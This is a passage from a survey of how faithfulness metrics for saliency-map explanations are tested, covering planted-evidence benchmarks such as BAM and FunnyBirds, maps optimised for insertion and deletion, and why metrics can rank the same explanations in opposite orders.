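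*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scores attributions by how well a predictor built from them reproduces the original model's output. On the same dataset, model and data split, its rankings of explanation methods had a correlation of 0.452 with those from the faithfulness correlation metric. Someone choosing a method could therefore easily pick a different one depending on which metric they used.

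In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness metric all poorly predicted how useful attribution methods were to people in practice. This counts against using the scores to predict usefulness, but it isn't evidence that they fail to measure faithfulness. An explanation can have one without the other, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random punctuation.

### Objects pasted into scenes

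Consistency checks can't show that a metric or a map is right, so researchers also construct data in a way that lets them know what the network uses. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark called BAM by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene gave 100 combinations, with 1,000 images of each. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each network depended on.

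| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, chance is 10%, so each network depends on its own half of the image. Yang and Kim don't claim to know how important any pixel is. They know only that the object matters more to the object network than to the scene network, and they test whether maps reflect this:

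contrast = G(object network) − G(scene network)

G is the average attribution of the object's pixels, with each map scaled from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM had the largest contrast of the saliency methods. The plain gradient had a low contrast, and guided backpropagation tended to give similar maps for both networks.

Another test uses only the scene network and compares an image containing a pasted object with the same image without it. Because this network does slightly better without the object, Yang and Kim argue that the object should get a lower attribution than the patch of scene it covers. Grad-CAM and the gradient passed this test most often. The gradient is among the best methods on this test but among the worst on another, although both tests use planted evidence from the same dataset.

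A third test adds a patch that looks like a dog but is optimised to leave the network's output almost unchanged, so the attribution of that region should stay within 10% of its earlier value. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the region a much higher attribution in over 80% of the images, and Yang and Kim count these cases as false positives.

Some of these may not be errors. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, and the patch adds 1 to x₁ and subtracts 1 from x₂. The output stays the same, and gradient times input correctly changes the two attributions by 1 and −1. But Yang and Kim keep only positive attributions, so the patch can look like evidence for the class. An optimised patch may well leave the output unchanged through such cancellation, because the optimisation constrains only the patch's total effect on the output.

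They also varied how informative a planted object was. They trained ten scene networks, pasting a dog into every image of one class (bamboo forest) for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The more classes contain dogs, the less a dog helps to identify the class. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only that class had dogs, and from 95% to 93% when all ten did. Grad-CAM's attributions followed this trend more closely than those of the other saliency methods. However, the drop was between 14 and 21 percentage points with dogs in up to six classes, and at most 2 points with dogs in seven or more. The ten networks therefore test roughly two levels of dependence on the dog, and a saliency method that distinguishes only those two levels will do well.

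### Features that the network has to use

Adding a clue to a dataset doesn't guarantee a network will use it. If a tester stamps a mark on every photograph of a wolf, the network can still recognise wolves by their faces. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) solves this by weakening the original evidence. In the extreme case with two classes, it reassigns the labels at random, so that nothing in the original images predicts the new label better than chance. It then changes part of each image according to the new label, for example by adding a mark. A network that is more than 50% accurate on new images must be using the change, so a faithful map should highlight it.

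This guarantees that the network uses something in the altered region, but not that it uses all of it. A network may recognise a mark by one corner, and a faithful map would then leave the rest dark. If only one class carries a mark, the evidence for the other class is the absence of a mark, which no pixel obviously represents. Giving each class its own mark would avoid this second problem.

### Birds with removable parts

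Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds* to remove evidence from an image without giving the network an unfamiliar input. They rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the software can draw any bird without one or more of these parts. The training images include birds with missing parts, and each such bird's label is split equally among all the species that have the remaining parts. A bird without a beak is therefore a normal input for the network, unlike a photograph with a black patch.

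To check a map, Hesse and colleagues add up the attributions within each part and compare the totals with the drop in the class's raw score when that part is missing:

SD = ½ + (1/2N) × Σ ρₙ

N is the number of images, and ρₙ is the rank correlation between the five totals and the five drops for image n. A perfect ordering gives 1, and random orderings give about 0.5. For example, if a map swaps the two most important parts and also swaps the two least important ones, ρₙ is 0.8 and the image contributes 0.9.

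They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method and found that all of them were weak on this score. Existing maps tended to find the important areas but did not reliably show which mattered more. Among the methods that work on any network, IG had the best average over all the measures. The ranking of the methods changed between VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The best overall result came from BagNet, a network that processes small patches of the image separately and combines the results linearly. This makes sense because a map with one number per region describes a sum of separate contributions better than it describes interactions.

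Redundancy among the parts may also explain some of the low scores. There are 2,592 combinations of parts and only 50 species, so beak, wings and tail alone identify about 80% of species. If a network has learned this, its output may hardly change when the eyes or feet are removed, and the ranking of several near-zero drops in output is then mostly noise. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their reference values assume each part acts independently, which may not be true in the real network.

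Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how far this assumption fails in vision transformers that explain their predictions by parts. In photographs, 8% to 52% of the evidence that a typical method credits to a part changed when they removed the other parts. A beak's importance in such a network depends on what else is visible, so even perfect control over the image doesn't give one correct number for it.

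### What planted evidence leaves open

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test with planted evidence is likely to fail harder ones, but may still be wrong about ordinary photographs if it passes. This argument is reasonable when the failure is as basic as highlighting the wrong half of the image. It is weaker when the test is used to rank methods, because the design of the planted evidence can favour some of them.

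The size of the evidence, for example, differs between benchmarks. BAM's objects are a third to half the size of the scene, and Grad-CAM does very well on them. The parts of the invented birds are small, and Grad-CAM and RISE tend to miss relevant ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest this may be due to poor localisation. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to the coarse grid of maps like Grad-CAM's. Combining layers of different resolution improved the maps' success at pointing to the object by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. Nobody knows in advance how large the decisive evidence is in an ordinary photograph, so it is unclear which benchmark is the better guide.

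Planted clues are also simpler than what networks usually learn. A network trained on photographs may combine fur texture, ear shape and background, and a method that finds a single pasted dog may still misjudge how much each of these features contributes. *AttributionLab* (2023) offers the most certainty because its data and networks are fully synthetic, but it acknowledges that its settings may look primitive next to real ones. Hesse and colleagues recommend running tests on natural images alongside their own.

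Researchers can use models with known explanations to test metrics as well as saliency maps. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used decision trees, which classify an input through a visible series of yes-or-no questions. They derived explanations that they regard as perfectly faithful, then ran two experiments on datasets of 52,000 images to see how existing metrics scored them. They concluded that none of the current metrics was reliable enough for real use.

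Even a decision tree doesn't fully settle which pixels an explanation should include. Suppose a tree first checks pixel A, then checks B if A is bright or C if A is dark, and predicts "wolf" if the second pixel is bright. When all three pixels are bright, the tree checks A and B. Darkening A alone would make it check C instead of B, but the prediction would stay the same because C is also bright. A therefore belongs in an explanation of the steps the tree took, but not in an explanation of what would change the prediction. A metric based on removing single pixels would penalise the explanation that includes A, and this wouldn't be a measurement error.

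### Optimising maps for insertion and deletion

If the area under a curve measures faithfulness, the obvious way to get faithful maps is to maximise it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with a method called Ra-NEM. It trains a second network, the explainer, to rank the pixels of an image using the classifier's internal signals. For an image x with d pixels, the area under the insertion curve is

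area = (1/d) × Σₖ P(x with only its top k pixels)

where k runs from 1 to d and P is the probability of the originally predicted class. Computing every term would take too long, so at each training step the method does the following:

1. The explainer scores the pixels of a training image.
2. The program draws a few random values of k and keeps the top k pixels for each.
3. It fills the remaining pixels with zeros, a blurred copy or noise.
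4. It runs the unchanged classifier and adjusts the explainer to raise P.

Because k is random, the average of P over many steps estimates the whole area. A small change in a pixel's score usually doesn't change which pixels are in the top k, so Møller and colleagues add random noise to the scores and use a smooth approximation of the selection to get usable gradients.

Møller and colleagues trained the explainers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 1,000 others, using the insertion area minus the deletion area as the score. Over four classifiers, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for IG and 0.294 for the gradient. IBA came second with 0.455, but its average leaves out the transformer. Ra-NEM ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. They think this happens because the explainer predicts a ranking from what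 it learned in training, whereas most of the other methods calculate theirs from the classifier's output for each image.

They argue only that, if people regard the areas under the curves as a good measure of faithfulness, maximising them directly is more principled than using a heuristic and hoping for a high score. To avoid fitting one version of the test too closely, they trained with three replacements and random values of k. The next table shows how the scores on one classifier, ConvNeXt, depended on the replacement used in the test.

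| Replacement in the test | RISE | IG | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.266 | 0.138 | 0.429 |
| Zeros | 0.267 | 0.191 | 0.466 |
| Blur | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.261 |

Ra-NEM leads in every row, but its lead over RISE falls from about 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with blur. Ra-NEM was also trained with all three replacements, so the table doesn't show whether it would keep its lead with a new one. On ResNet-50, changing the prediction required setting 16.8% of the image to zero in Ra-NEM's order and 24.2% in RISE's, but this is also a removal test with a replacement used in Ra-NEM's training.

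Ra-NEM also passes the MPRT, with a rank correlation of 0.051 between maps before and after randomisation. Møller and colleagues infer that the explainer depends on how the classifier works and hasn't simply learned to outline objects. That doesn't follow if the explainer stays the same while the classifier's weights are randomised. The explainer takes the classifier's internal signals as input, so randomising the weights would scramble its maps even if it had only learned to find objects in those signals.

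Things other than faithfulness can also raise the score, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a more faithful map. A random map beat RISE in one deletion test, and an edge detector had a larger area under the accuracy information curve than IG on ResNet50. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM that can outperform leading methods on existing metrics. Ordinary methods benefit from weaknesses in the metrics by accident, but training on the score rewards an explainer for finding them. The explainer might, for example, learn to keep pixels in a pattern whose outline suggests the class.

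There is no direct evidence that Ra-NEM does this, and independent tests could settle the matter. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which also trains a method for deletion and insertion, checked it with ROAD and with a benchmark of outlined objects. ROAD fills removed pixels using their neighbours, whereas the paper's main tests use black, mean and blurred references. The method kept its advantage, which makes it less likely that the gains come from one kind of replacement, although ROAD is still a removal test and the outlines measure location. Planted evidence would be a stronger check, because exploiting the test would not lead an explainer to mark the planted feature.

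Optimising the area also assumes that one ranking of pixels can give the best set at every size. Møller and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity, meaning that the best set of k pixels must be contained in the best set of k + 1. Suppose region A alone gives a probability of 0.6, B or C alone gives 0.1, B and C together give 0.9, and A with either of them gives 0.6. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking gives both. Møller and colleagues accept that monotonicity is unrealistic for many models, but reply that anyone who presents a single map per image makes the same assumption, and that the alternative is a different map for each k.

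### When sufficiency and comprehensiveness prefer opposite maps

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between metrics would remain even if every measurement were perfect. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, one metric rates explanation e above e′ and the other rates e′ above e. Their example can be told with an image of four regions, A to D. The network gives the whole image a score of 20 and gives these scores when only two regions are visible:

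| Visible regions | A and B | A and D | B and C | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Removing region A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only a map's top two regions remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two regions are removed, so higher is better. Infidelity here is the average squared difference between each region's attribution and the drop from removing that region alone, so lower is better.

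| Attributions of A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Keeping B and C leaves a score of 7, while keeping C and D leaves 6, so the map that marks B and C does better on sufficiency. Removing B and C leaves a score of 5 from A and D, while removing C and D leaves a score of 1 from A and B, so the map that marks C and D does better on comprehensiveness. The map in the first row exactly predicts the drop in score from removing each region alone, yet it comes last on both of the other metrics. The example has no noise or uncertainty about the model, so more images or better replacements couldn't make the metrics agree.

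To show where metrics differ, Shanklin and colleagues write each of them as

Faith(e) = 𝒜 over comparisons ω drawn from ν, of ℓ(ω)

The distribution ν determines which altered inputs are compared with the original. The assessment ℓ scores the model's response to each one, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines these scores into one number. AOPC, for example, removes the image's top-ranked regions and averages the resulting drops in the model's score. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of features and computes the correlation between the drop in score for each set and the sum of its attributions. The framework covers eight existing metrics, but not tests that change the model, such as ROAR.

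### Measurement error or different questions

On the measurement-error view, faithfulness is one quantity, the metrics measure it imperfectly, and researchers should look for the most accurate metric. Shanklin and colleagues think the metrics share the general requirement that an explanation be accurate about the model's behaviour, but that this requirement is incomplete. A metric has nothing definite to measure until someone decides whether a map is meant to show necessary or sufficient regions.

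The results of Tomsett and colleagues show both kinds of disagreement. AOPC in MoRF order is meant to measure the same thing with either of the two replacement colours, so measurement error probably explains much of why the two versions correlate at only 0.57 to 0.77. The near-zero correlations between AOPC and the single-pixel score are easier to explain by a difference in what the two measure, since removing 100 pixels together can have effects that removing any single pixel does not. Shanklin and colleagues allow for such mixtures. They say the setting determines whether the choice of replacement belongs to the definition of faithfulness or to the measurement.

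They argue that the intended use of an explanation has to justify the choice of metric, and they test this on credit decisions. A lender in the United States who refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor.

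If the notice is supposed to help applicants find errors or improve their record, that counts against the Shapley ranking. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone also has a flaw. When two problems each trigger the same penalty, fixing only one has no effect, so this method would identify neither, as with redundant pixels. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, but doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. Their approach narrows the choice of metric but doesn't always determine it.

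The intended use of a saliency map can narrow the choice of metric. An engineer who wants to know whether a wolf classifier would fail without snow needs the deletion metric, while someone checking whether a small part of a scan is enough to support a diagnosis needs the insertion metric. But almost any metric suits some use, so researchers may choose the use after seeing the scores.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that standard metrics ignore which question the user wants a map to answer. A user may want to know why the network chose "husky", why it chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu", or why it classified the image as a dog at all. Deletion curves track the probability of a single class, so they suit only the first question. For comparisons between two classes, Elisha and colleagues remove the salient pixels in steps and measure the area under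 the difference between the two probabilities. A map that marks features common to all dogs could score well on ordinary deletion for "husky" but badly on this test, because removing those features can lower both probabilities together.
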